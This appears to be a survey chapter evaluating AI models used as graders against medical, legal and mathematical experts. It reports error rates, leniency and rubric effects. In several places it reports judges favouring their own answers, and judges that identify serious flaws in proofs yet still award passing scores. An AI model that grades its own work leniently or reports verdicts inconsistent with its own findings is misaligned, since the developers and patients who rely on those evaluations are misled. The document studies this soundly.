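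On the 743 answers left after exclusions, the experts accepted 220 and the judge 270. Together with the kappa, these totals imply that the judge passed about 83 answers that the experts rejected and failed about 33 that they accepted, a false acceptance rate of about 16% and a false rejection rate of 15%. Because the experts rejected most of the answers, those 83 made up almost a third of everything the judge passed. The experts agreed with each other much more closely, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) of 0.921. That figure covers only a small set of control answers and excludes the one expert who stood out from the rest, so it probably overstates how well experts agree on ordinary answers.

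A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements and found six patterns:

- The answer added something unnecessary that contained an error.
- It addressed a valid reading of the question that the exam had not intended.
- It was less specific than the official answer.
- It used medical terms that do not exist, including hybrids of Polish with English or Latin.
- It used real terms with the wrong meaning.
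- It misspelled medical terms.

According to Lasik and colleagues, the judge relied on an answer's overlap with the official one and often missed errors elsewhere in the answer. The experts paid more attention to clinical and linguistic mistakes. The second and third patterns arise instead because a question written for five options can have several defensible answers once the options are removed. In those cases, the official answer is an incomplete guide to grading.

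### Finding what an answer leaves out

An omission is harder to notice than a wrong word in a short answer because it isn't visible on the page. A grader will notice that an answer about a medicine omits a dangerous interaction only if they know about the interaction and consider it essential. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges can notice such omissions in answers to patients. The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, a medically trained model called OpenBioLLM-70B, and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Mini. Each judge used a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on potential harm, and a checklist.

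The main measure of success was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For MedExpert, a set of 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, clinicians had recorded each omission and how much harm it could do. The judges' AUC on this set ranged from 0.49 to 0.56. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to reread at least 90% of all answers, so the judges would have saved them almost no work.

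On a second set, taken from HealthBench, the best AUC was 0.66. This is weaker evidence about clinicians, because the "clinician" verdicts came from GPT-4.1 applying the physicians' criteria. DeLucia and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 for its F1 score in HealthBench's validation. They give that score as 0.79, but the correct figure is 0.709. The MedExpert labels come from clinicians, but if two clinicians would often record different omissions for the same answer, no judge could reach a high AUC on them. All three judges are also older or smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the result may be out of date.

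The study also compared the reasons that AI judges and clinicians gave for their verdicts. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission in 24.6% of cases, partly overlapping omissions in 45.2%, and entirely different ones in 30.2%. In one case, a pregnant user asked about lifting weights. The clinician cited the lack of a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge cited the lack of a list of symptoms that should make the user stop and of conditions that rule out lifting altogether.

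GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, matched the reasons, so these percentages also depend on an AI's judgment. It's also hard to call 24.6% low without knowing how often two clinicians would name the same omission. The different reasons hardly matter for counting incomplete answers, but a developer who uses the judge's comments to rewrite an answer may add the symptom list and still leave out the warning about falling weights.

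Some judges were more lenient than others. On MedExpert, Llama with the three-point scale caught practically none of the incomplete answers. GPT-5 Mini with the five-point scale caught 93% of them but, judging by its precision, also flagged nearly nine in ten of the complete ones. With the three-point scale, GPT-5 Mini caught 52% of the incomplete answers and flagged about four in ten of the complete ones. Its AUC barely changed, from 0.56 to 0.55. Changing the rubric made the judge stricter or more lenient without making it better at telling good answers from bad ones. Li and colleagues describe a similar case in medical education, where an AI examiner graded leniently until it was instructed to mark more strictly.

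When the AI judges wrongly failed an answer, 50% to 81% of the errors, depending on the rubric, came from requiring something clinicians considered optional. When they wrongly passed one, 49% to 77% of the errors came from failing to detect an omission the clinician had identified. Adding graded examples to the prompt led the judges to detect more omissions, but they then more often rated those omissions as unimportant.

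### When the patient leaves something out

When a question lacks information needed to answer it, a good reply should say so, ask for it, or avoid a firm conclusion. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* tested this by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and having four models answer. The same models then judged whether each answer handled the missing information properly. Two independent clinicians graded 50 of the answers without knowing which model had written them or what the judges had decided.

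The stricter clinician passed 26 of the 50 answers and the other passed 35. The table measures every grader against the stricter clinician. The other clinician's row is calculated from the published pass and agreement rates.

| Grader | Answers passed | Passed among the 24 rejected | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42 | 17 | 71% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 16 | 67% | 8% |
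| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 12 | 50% | 8% |
| Other clinician | 35 | 11 | 46% | 8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 33 | 9 | 38% | 8% |

The judges and the more lenient clinician were all more permissive than the stricter clinician. Gemini and Grok differed from the stricter clinician about as much as the lenient one did. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 passed more bad answers, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more permissive than the lenient clinician. The result therefore supports a warning about particular judges more than a general claim that AI judges are too lenient. The kappa between the two clinicians was only 0.47, which fits the earlier finding that physicians disagree most when a question lacks context.

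The deletions were crude. Most of them cut a word in half, and the study's author, a physician, judged that only 19 of the 33 distinct prompts behind these answers lacked information needed for an answer. Some prompts were requests to rewrite a text, where uncertainty is irrelevant. The judges were more lenient than the human consensus by 21 percentage points on all 50 answers, and by 29 points on the clinical questions that did lack essential information. Bad test items therefore don't explain the leniency, though the human consensus includes the author's own labels.

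GPT-5.5 also judged its own answers more leniently than the other three judges did. It rated its answers overconfident on 14% of the shortened questions, compared with 30% by the other judges' verdicts. Its own verdicts ranked it second of the four models, while the other judges' verdicts ranked it close to last. Part of the gap arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient with every model. Adjusting for this reduced its preference for its own answers from 16 to 11 percentage points, and with so few answers, the interval around its individual effect includes zero.

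MedQADE also suggests, with far more data, that judges favor their own answers. Four of five judges passed their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did, while Qwen3-4B passed its own 4 points less often. These figures may overstate the preference because Philipp and colleagues did not subtract each judge's general leniency. The shared gaps in knowledge mentioned earlier may also explain part of it.

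### Judges that never abstain

In MedQADE, physicians and AI judges could abstain if they lacked the expertise to assess an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges closest to the physicians, abstained on none of the 19,000 answers, and five other judges abstained on no more than 0.51%. The two smallest judges abstained on 4.2% and 6.4% of answers, but their abstentions had little to do with how hard the physicians found the question.

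A judge that rarely abstains can still grade well. Gemini 3 Flash nearly matched the physicians while grading everything. A neurologist has a good reason to skip a question on childhood infections, but a general-purpose model has no specialty and so lacks that reason to abstain. Without abstentions, though, a hospital or developer gets no warning about which verdicts to check. Abstention rates alone don't show whether a judge's errors cluster where physicians abstain. If the errors do cluster there, physicians' abstentions would identify the answers that most need a human grader.

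Disagreement between judges may serve the same purpose. In the missing-information study, all four judges passed 31 of the 50 answers, and the stricter clinician rejected 8 of these. At least one judge rejected each of the other 19, and the clinician rejected 16 of them. Sending only those 19 answers to a physician would have caught two thirds of the answers the clinician rejected, with 38% of the answers reviewed. That is much better than the triage that DeLucia and colleagues simulated with single judges, but it is based on 50 answers and one clinician's standard.

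### What makes agreement high or low

Li and colleagues report a median of 83% agreement with experts across 13 health-care studies. Agreement in the individual studies ranges from 66% to 96%. The lowest figure comes from GPT-5.2 sorting links between biomedical terms into four categories, and the highest from a panel of four models grading multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. Neither task involves a long answer. Part of the range also reflects the number of possible verdicts, since two graders agree by chance less often with four labels than with two.

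How the judge is compared with experts matters just as much. The judge mentioned earlier scored 32 percentage points lower when it had to match the majority of experts instead of at least one. When experts split on a pass-or-fail question, either verdict matches at least one of them, so the score on that looser standard tends to rise as experts disagree more.

AI judges generally agree with experts more on facts than on matters of judgment. A judge that checked 13,290 separate statements about hospital stays agreed with experts on 89%, while agreement on mental-health counselling was 73%. Similarly, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with experts' when it assessed clinical skills in the style of a practical examination, but the newer GPT-4o reached only 0.48 on the safety of counselling replies. Agreement can also be low on factual tasks, however. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78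 when it checked medical concepts in their original form, but 0.24 when researchers had altered them. A judge tested only on ordinary material can therefore look much more reliable than it is at catching unusual errors.

Long answers are harder to grade mainly because they can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so a single overall verdict depends on how the grader weighs the two. HealthBench avoids this by grading each reply on a series of yes-or-no questions. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, did something similar for second opinions on difficult published cases. Their rubric scores factual grounding, coherence of reasoning, treatment plans and safety separately, and they used physicians' ratings on 110 cases to calibrate an AI judge on each criterion. The judge then scored 3,040 reports on 190 other cases. Separate scores give developers far more detail than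 one overall grade, but their accuracy depends on how well the calibration holds on new cases.

Short answers, factual questions and visible reference answers often occur together, as in MedQADE, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. The completeness study by DeLucia and colleagues comes closest to a controlled comparison. When the judges had to decide for themselves what the HealthBench answers lacked, their AUC was at most 0.66. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when they received the physicians' criteria for the same answers. The researchers rightly exclude the higher figures from their results, because GPT-4.1 had used the same criteria to produce the labels, which guarantees some agreement. The size of the increase still suggests that these judges could check a physician's list far better than they could write one. On MedExpert, where the judges had to generate their own checklists,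 the AUC was 0.50 or 0.51.

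## AI judges and lawyers on legal analysis and citations

Legal answers, like long clinical ones, are hard to grade because the grader has to notice what is missing. Legal answers also rest on statutes, regulations and court decisions, and nobody can tell from an answer alone whether a case it cites exists or supports the point.

### What a lawyer checks

An AI judge that sees only the question and the answer can make some of the checks a lawyer makes when reviewing an answer.

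| Part of the answer | What the text alone shows | What else the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Issues found | Whether the answer deals with the issues it raises | A list of the issues that matter |
| Rule stated | Whether the rule is clear and the answer keeps to it | The statute or leading case |
| Authority exists | Whether the citation has a plausible form | A database of statutes and cases |
| Authority is in force | Almost nothing | A record of later amendments and rulings |
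| Authority supports the point | Whether the answer explains the connection | The text of the authority |
| Application to the facts | Whether the facts match the question and meet each condition of the stated rule | Little, if the stated rule is right |
| Conclusion | Whether it follows from the earlier steps | The correct outcome, where there is one |

A capable model was trained on a great deal of law and can fill in some of the last column from memory. But it can't recall decisions published after its training ended, and it can't reliably tell whether a recollection is accurate without looking it up. Most researchers therefore give the AI judge a court's own reasoning or an official marking scheme. These cover the issues, the rule and the conclusion, but rarely include the text of the authorities.

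### Issue by issue in Korean civil cases

Lee, On and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable result in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*. They collected 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments and had Gemini 2.0 Flash turn each one into a tree of issues. The claimant's demand is at the top, and below it are the points on which it depends, each with a party's argument and the court's conclusion. In one case, a beneficiary sued an insurer after a man's death. The insurer had to pay only if the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident, and whether it was external depended on whether he had choked or collapsed from an existing condition.

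The researchers corrected the 300 test cases by hand. They also excluded cases whose outcome depends on a court's discretion, such as compensation for pain and suffering, so each remaining case had one correct order. A model received the facts and the demand, then predicted the order and gave its reasons. Its score out of 10 was

$$\text{score} = 5f + \frac{2c + 3r}{N}$$

where $f$ is 1 if the final order is right and 0 otherwise, $N$ is the number of issues below the top of the tree, $c$ is how many of them the answer covers, and $r$ is how many it both covers and decides as the court did.

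Seven licensed lawyers, in two groups that could not confer, marked answers to 44 cases with 300 issues in total. The two groups agreed with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. For agreement with the lawyers, GPT and Gemini judges had alphas of 0.62 to 0.74, while the open-weight Gemma 3 12B had 0.53 and Gemma 3 4B only 0.20. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

The lawyers spent a total of 12.78 hours on their narrow task, or about 77 seconds per verdict, including the time to read the case and the answer. They could work this quickly because the tree already showed which issues mattered and what the court had decided.

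The alpha of 0.87 also depends heavily on the easiest verdict, which is whether the final order matches the court's. This version of alpha squares the difference between two scores. If two lawyers disagree about the order, their scores differ by 5 points, but in a case with seven lower issues, a disagreement about one of them changes the score by at most 5/7 of a point. After squaring, the disagreement about the order counts at least 49 times as much. The figure is therefore good evidence that lawyers agree about the order, but weaker evidence that they agree on each issue.

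Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely denied credit that the lawyers gave, but it often gave credit that they denied. According to Lee and colleagues, it accepted legal concepts that were similar to the right one but not the same. The lawyers had been told to be generous about whether an answer covered an issue, and to accept any legally equivalent argument, but to be strict about conclusions. They had to fail an answer that gave the wrong starting date for interest or confused a joint obligation with a quasi-joint one. Smaller models tended to be stricter than larger ones, and the researchers give this as the reason some of them agreed better with the lawyers.

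### Step by step in human-rights cases

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* reports contrary evidence. GPT-5.4 assessed recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court decides such cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with expression and whether that interference had a basis in law, pursued a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, compared GPT-5.4's assessment with the court's own and scored how comprehensively it handled each step, from 1 to 5. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored the assessments under the same protocol.

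The AI judges agreed with one another more closely than the students did, and the students' alpha was only 0.09. The researchers attribute this low alpha to scores bunching at the top of the scale, and point out that 87% of the scores were within one point of each other. But when most scores are 4 or 5, two graders will usually be within a point of each other even if they disagree about which answers are better.

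The low alpha also limits how well any judge could have done. If alpha is treated as the share of variation in one student's scores that reflects real differences between answers, the highest correlation a perfect judge could expect with the average of three students is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{3 \times 0.09}{1 + 2 \times 0.09}} \approx 0.48$$

GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 with the students' average is about two thirds of that maximum, and Claude's 0.16 is about one third. This estimate assumes that the students erred independently, and it depends on the 0.09, which is itself uncertain. Still, it makes GPT-5.5's result look less poor than the raw correlation does. The study doesn't establish whether these judges could replace the students.

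The study's judges and students both preferred the answers GPT-5.4 wrote with an expert's step-by-step instructions, and they ranked the other two prompts in the same order. Each judge also agreed with the students 96% to 98% of the time about whether a step was present. However, the students found about 98% of the steps present, so a judge that always answered yes would have agreed with them about as often. On conciseness, the judges agreed with one another no better than the students did (0.08 for the judges and 0.11 for the students). The finding that the judges shared a standard therefore applies only to comprehensiveness.

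### Why the two results differ

The difference probably comes from the form of the question. Two lawyers can usually agree on whether an answer discussed the cause of death and reached the court's conclusion about it. They have much less to guide them when they decide whether a discussion of necessity deserves a 4 or a 5, and lawyers differ even on which facts in a case matter. The presence of a reference doesn't explain the difference, because both groups of judges could consult the court's reasoning. The strength of the judges doesn't explain it either, because the human-rights study used much newer ones.

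Lee and colleagues tested part of this explanation by giving their AI judges the full court judgment and asking for a single score from 0 to 10, with descriptions of what several of the scores meant. The AI judges agreed with one another less on this scale than when they scored issue by issue. Lawyers did not use the single scale, so the test shows that the issue list made AI judges more consistent, but not that it brought them closer to lawyers. Two studies cited in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* support the idea that this kind of structure also brings AI judges closer to experts. In one, based on the Greek bar exam, AI judges matched experts only when experts had first marked the relevant passages in model answers. In the other, splitting answers into separate legal statements improved the AI judges' correlation with experts.

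Differences in the answers may also explain some of the gap. Lee and colleagues used answers from 12 models, from a 4B open-weight model to o3, while all the human-rights answers came from GPT-5.4. Alpha compares the disagreement between graders with the spread of the scores, so equally careful graders get a higher alpha when the answers vary more in quality. One study also used licensed lawyers as graders, while the other used students. Because the studies differ in all these ways, comparing them can't show how much each difference matters.

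Both samples are small. If alpha behaves roughly like a correlation, 44 answers give a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 0.85 around the best Korean judge's 0.74, and about 0.77 to 0.93 around the lawyers' 0.87, so the judge may be nearly as good as a lawyer or much worse. The human-rights study has 240 scored steps, but each answer accounts for four of them and the answers cover only 22 cases, so the steps carry less information than 240 independent scores would.

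### Rankings, appeals and briefs

*Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás et al., 2026) used eight examinations that Brazil holds to select its judges. Twenty-three models answered 74 questions, some of which required a complete civil or criminal judgment. Four AI judges (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) scored every answer against the official marking schemes. Their rankings of the models were almost identical, with a Kendall's W of 0.984, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings.

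This is strong evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on which of the four judges a developer picks. It doesn't show that a Brazilian examiner would rank the models the same way, because no examiner graded the answers. Close agreement was easier to reach because the models' average scores ranged widely, from 1.82 to 6.97 out of 10, and because averaging over 74 questions cancels many errors on individual answers. The judges agreed less about the marks themselves. The best model received 6.45 from GPT-5.1 and 7.43 from Gemini 3 Pro, so with a pass mark of 7, it would have failed with one judge and passed with the other.

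Pires and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 write answers with access to the marking schemes, and the judges gave these an average of 9.96. This suggests that the judges give full marks to answers that follow the scheme closely. The researchers go further and conclude that the judges can recognise excellent work, but a lawyer might still find a mistake in such an answer that the scheme doesn't mention. They acknowledge that agreement isn't the same as correctness and recommend having people grade a sample. They also cite an earlier benchmark, based on the Brazilian bar exam, in which AI scores correlated strongly with those of human experts.

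Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AppellateGen*, did compare their judge with people. Models drafted Chinese appeal judgments from the first court's decision and any new evidence. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the drafts from 0 to 5 on four criteria, and four legal experts reviewed 50 cases. The rank correlations between the judge and the experts were:

| Criterion | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|
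| Verdict matches the real one | 0.77 |
| Reasoning | 0.71 |
| Statutes cited and applied | 0.63 |
| Facts and new evidence | 0.45 |

The judge had to give 0 for the verdict whenever a draft upheld a decision that the real court had reversed, or reversed one that the court had upheld. If the experts followed the same rule, it guaranteed some of the agreement on that criterion. With 50 cases, the correlation of 0.63 for statutes has a rough 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.77. The separate kappa of 0.45 on reversals is only moderate on the usual scale, although Yang and colleagues call it substantial. Correlations also don't show whether the judge was lenient, and without a figure for agreement among the four experts, there is no human standard for comparison.

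Expert grades can also be unreliable. In *BRIEFME*, Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) had o3-mini score section headings from briefs, which are lawyers' written arguments, to the US Supreme Court. The expert raters they recruited often disagreed with one another. Some gave generic or irrelevant reasons, and the researchers suspected them of using AI tools. A researcher on the team with a relevant background then reviewed both sets of ratings and considered o3-mini more reliable than the raters.

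That favourable verdict rests on one person's review. The judge also gave GPT-4o's headings an average of 4.3 out of 5 and the lawyers' headings 3.4. The researchers discarded about 43% of the lawyers' headings because of low scores, although they had chosen Supreme Court briefs because accomplished lawyers write them. Perhaps many of the headings are poor, but o3-mini may also give higher scores to a style these lawyers don't use. Scoring a heading for clarity and persuasiveness also doesn't require checking the law behind it.

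### A Polish exam with official grades

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, compared GPT-4o's grades with official ones on the exam for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Candidates must write a judgment on a set of facts within two hours. Three models took the 2025 exam, and the official committee graded their answers. GPT-4o then graded the same answers using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. Each cell in the table gives the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second.

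| Script by | Total (100) | Legal provisions (30) | Analysis of facts (30) | Language (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 / 88 | 0 / 28 | 5 / 27 | 7 / 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 / 90 | 0 / 28 | 8 / 27 | 7 / 8 |
| Bielik 11B, a Polish model | 8 / 85 | 0 / 28 | 4 / 25 | 3 / 8 |

A candidate needs 50 points and no fundamental errors to pass. The committee would have failed all three scripts, but GPT-4o gave each a comfortable pass. Subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't correct this, because GPT-4o's mark was 51 points higher than the committee's for the best script and 77 points higher for the worst. GPT-4o gave the three scripts similar marks and ranked Claude's first, while the committee ranked GPT-4.1's first.

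All three scripts scored zero for legal provisions, for different reasons. Bielik only repeated provisions quoted in the exam paper, without interpreting them. Claude misapplied several provisions and cited articles that don't exist. GPT-4.1 also relied on the provisions in the exam paper, and added past rulings that were irrelevant or misapplied. GPT-4o gave 28 out of 30 each time, even though it was instructed to check that the laws existed and applied. Its lack of a legal database can't fully explain this, because it overrated the analysis of facts almost as badly even when it had the correct analysis for comparison.

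The committee's marks are open to question. It reportedly faulted Claude for naming one panel member instead of three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the case required one. Both comments can't be right, though the mistake may be in the researchers' account. Without a second committee, we also can't tell how much official examiners differ. Even so, ordinary disagreements between examiners are unlikely to explain gaps of more than 50 points.

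The claim in the title is too broad for a study of three scripts and one judge. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did far worse than the best judges of early 2026 on the correctness pairs described earlier. The exam shows that a correct analysis and an official marking scheme don't guarantee a usable grade, but no one has tested whether a current judge would make the same mistakes.

### Three kinds of citation error

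An answer can cite an authority that doesn't exist, a real one that doesn't support the claim, or one that is no longer good law. Karp and colleagues cite a preregistered study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% even in commercial legal research tools that retrieve sources before answering.

Invented authorities are the easiest errors to catch, because checking them mostly means looking them up. An American case citation consists of a volume number, the name of a series of law reports and a page number. Woo and colleagues used a program to extract these citations, then retrieved the full text of 24,525 cited cases from CourtListener, an online database. They did this to build a search benchmark, but the same two steps would flag most invented cases. A real case with a mistyped page number would also fail the lookup, so somebody still has to review the failures. The check is much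 harder in Korea because the public has no free access to court judgments, and Lee and colleagues considered it infeasible.

Checking that a cited case exists won't reveal whether it is relevant to the claim. Suppose a prisoner asks a model whether a prison may withhold photocopies his family posted to him. The response cites *Axel Springer AG v. Germany* for the claim that the burden of checking mail is never a sufficient reason. It also includes the claim that the prison relied on that burden alone and therefore violated his freedom of expression.

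The answer cites *Axel Springer*, an important judgment on freedom of expression, but that case concerned a newspaper's reports about a television actor's arrest, not prison mail. The answer's rule is also wrong. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, one of the cases in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, the court accepted that checking large numbers of photocopies would place an unreasonable burden on prison staff, and it found the restriction proportionate. A lookup would confirm that the citation is real, and the answer applies its rule correctly and draws a conclusion that follows. An AI judge would therefore have to read *Axel Springer* to find the first error, and would need *Tergek* or a similar case to find the second. A lawyer could not use the answer unless both were corrected.

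Researchers often compare an answer's citations with those in the real judgment instead of reading the cited authorities. Yang and colleagues instructed their AI judge to give 4 or 5 points for the statutory articles that the appeal court had used, and 0 or 1 for non-existent or completely irrelevant ones. Such comparison works reasonably well for statutes, because a rule usually has one article number, but badly for case law, where many decisions may state the same rule. Lee and colleagues found at least 25 Korean Supreme Court decisions associated with one rule about debtors who dispose of assets to avoid paying, but each judgment cited only one or two of them. An AI judge that accepted only those would reject many correct citations, so Lee and colleagues left citations out of their score.

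The same problem affects Woo and colleagues' search results. The best method they tested returned the case cited in a brief among its first five results only 31.5% of the time. Some of the other results may have supported the brief's point equally well, but somebody would have to read them to find out.

The human-rights study measured a simpler kind of citation, references to numbered paragraphs in the facts of the case. A program found that every paragraph GPT-5.4 cited existed. However, GPT-5.4 cited about 21 paragraphs per case while the court cited about 13, so many of its references may have been unnecessary. The study was a weak test of whether GPT-5.4 invents cases, because the researchers had given it a list of the cases the court cited.

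Outdated authority is the least studied of the three errors. Lawyers check for it with a citator, a service that records how later decisions and legislation have treated a case or statute. They still have to read the later decision, since a court can overrule a case on one point and leave the rest intact. Yang and colleagues chose judgments from 2021 to 2024 because China's Civil Code and a major criminal-law amendment took effect in 2021. This gave their benchmark a stable body of law, but their results therefore provide little evidence about whether the AI judge would notice a repealed article. If the law has changed since a judgment was issued, an AI judge that compares answers with that judgment may reward an answer that repeats the old rule and fail one that states the new rule correctly.

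None of these studies reports how often an AI judge catches each kind of error. The Polish exam comes closest, but its marks for legal provisions don't separate invented articles, misapplied ones and missing interpretation. A direct test would take answers that lawyers have verified and replace one citation at a time with an invented, irrelevant or overruled authority. Researchers could then measure how often the AI judge accepts each kind of error, with and without access to a legal database, and compare that with the rate for lawyers who have the same access.

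## AI judges and mathematicians on proofs

A legal answer with one weak step may still be useful if its conclusion is right, but a proof with one invalid step proves nothing until somebody repairs it, even if the statement is true. A judge grading a proof therefore has to check every step, not just compare a final answer with an answer key, and small error rates add up. If a judge wrongly objects to each step of a valid 40-step proof 1% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it rejects about a third of such proofs, because $1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33$. A developer could tell the judge to overlook minor objections, but it would then overlook some fatal errors too.

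A single extra assumption can invalidate a proof. One problem in *QEDBENCH*, a benchmark of university mathematics, concerned graphs in general, including infinite ones. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro both wrote proofs that relied on the graph being finite, and the experts gave each proof 0.25 out of 1.

A model solution is also less useful than an answer key, because a valid proof may look nothing like it. Another problem in the benchmark asks for a proof of an identity about counting permutations. One proof pairs up permutations so that most of them cancel out, and another manipulates power series. A judge has to accept either, though they would have hardly a line in common.

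### University proofs

*QEDBENCH*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, has 272 late undergraduate and early graduate problems from ten fields. Five models, the "solvers", each attempted every problem. The 48 expert graders ranged from people with some doctoral coursework to holders of a PhD. They spent more than 1,000 hours on the work, or about 45 minutes per proof. They chose from six scores between 0 and 1, and a proof passed with 0.9 or more. Under the general rubric, a proof that fails to explain a minor point earns 0.9, and a proof with one isolated mistake earns 0.75.

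Seven AI judges, all released by the end of 2025, graded the same proofs. Each judge received a rubric for the specific problem, drafted by GPT-5.2 Pro and revised by the experts. Judges had to give a bare number before any reasons, so a model without built-in reasoning could not work through the proof before scoring it. The researchers also let judges write a critique in some runs. They report that judges often identified a serious flaw in these critiques but still gave a generous score.

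Experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table shows three of the judges. The agreement and kappa columns, and the false rejection rates for Llama and GPT, are calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Proofs passed | False acceptance | False rejection | Agreement with experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 74% | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 79% | 0.50 |
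| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 82% | 0.56 |

Llama passes three quarters of the proofs that experts fail. GPT-5.2 Pro comes closest to the experts in most fields, but it still passes more than a third of those proofs.

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is closest to the experts' 67.7%, which the researchers describe as the best alignment. At these rates, the experts would pass 677 of 1,000 proofs and fail 323. DeepSeek would pass 128 of the 323 bad proofs and fail 83 of the 677 good ones. These errors partly cancel in the total, so DeepSeek would pass 722 proofs, only 45 too many, but 211 of its verdicts would be wrong. A developer who compared only pass rates would choose DeepSeek over GPT-5.2 Pro, even though GPT-5.2 Pro makes fewer errors of both kinds.

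### How bad the accepted proofs were

Some of the proofs counted in the 38% false acceptance rate were near misses. Experts often gave 0.75 to proofs in analysis that were sound apart from a few subtle gaps. If a judge gives such a proof 0.9, that counts as a false acceptance, even though the judge's score is only one step above the experts' on the scale.

The experts' own scores near the pass mark are also debatable. One grader gave a Gemini proof in abstract algebra 0.75 and asked for "small improvements", mainly a reason why a map leaves the rational numbers unchanged. Under the general rubric, that omission looks like an oversight, which would score 0.9 and pass. Another grader called a Claude proof wrong but still gave it 0.75, then gave another model's proof of the same problem some credit because the problem was so hard. The researchers criticise AI judges for the same generosity.

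Other false acceptances are much harder to excuse. One algebra problem asked for a proof of a false statement. One solver's proof claimed that polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, which contradicts a standard textbook fact. Experts gave 0 or 0.25 to the attempts they discuss, while nearly every AI judge, including GPT-5.2 Pro, gave scores of 0.9.

A false statement in a problem can also lead a judge to mark down a good answer. In a problem on minimum spanning trees (the sets of links that connect all points of a network with the lowest total weight), one direction of the claimed equivalence was false. DeepSeek-V3 acknowledged that a solver's counterexample was correct, but gave the answer 0.75 because it hadn't proved the equivalence as stated. The instruction to grade "EXCLUSIVELY on the rubric" may have contributed to both mistakes, because a judge that follows it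 literally has little reason to question the problem itself.

### Lenient in combinatorics, harsh in complex analysis

The judges' bias differed by field. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, Llama scored proofs an average of 0.36 higher than the experts did, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, the calculus of complex numbers, DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs 0.14 lower than the experts did, and Grok 4 scored them 0.15 lower. The researchers suggest that the judges give high scores to combinatorial arguments that only look rigorous and mark down complex analysis proofs for omitting routine steps that any expert would accept without proof.

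That may be right, but differences in proof quality between fields could produce much of the same pattern. A judge with DeepSeek-V3's overall error rates would pass 59% of proofs in a field where experts pass 40% (0.40 × 0.877 + 0.60 × 0.396), and 85% in a field where experts pass 95% (0.95 × 0.877 + 0.05 × 0.396). It would look 19 points too lenient in the first field and 10 points too harsh in the second, although its error rates are the same in both.

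The actual fields differed in this way. Experts passed only 9% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's combinatorics proofs and 27% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, while the solvers were close to perfect in complex analysis. The match is rough because the published biases are based on average scores, while this calculation uses pass rates. Error rates for each field would show whether the judges apply different standards in different fields.

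The samples are also small. The combinatorics pass rates quoted for three solvers are all multiples of one eleventh, so combinatorics may have had as few as 11 problems. Complex analysis may have had only six or slightly more.

### Whether judges ignore rubrics

The researchers also tested whether a stricter rubric would bring the judges' scores closer to the experts'. The "expert" rubric allows proofs to use standard graduate-level theorems. The "course-specific" rubric penalises proofs that use advanced theorems without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts was 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course-specific one. The researchers call this "rubric insensitivity" and conclude that a model's built-in standard for proofs largely overrides its instructions.

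The test can't support that conclusion, because the human experts graded only under the expert rubric. Suppose a proof correctly applies an advanced theorem without deriving it. The experts pass it because their rubric allows this. A judge using the course rubric should fail it, but the comparison counts that as a disagreement. A judge that followed the course rubric perfectly would therefore disagree with the experts wherever the two rubrics differ. Correlation also wouldn't show a uniform drop in scores.

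The error rates show that the judges did respond. The expert-rubric false rejection rates for GPT and Llama are again calculated.

| Judge | False acceptance, expert rubric | False acceptance, course rubric | False rejection, expert rubric | False rejection, course rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | 34.4% | 9% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 35.1% | 12.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | 72.1% | 2% | 3.4% |

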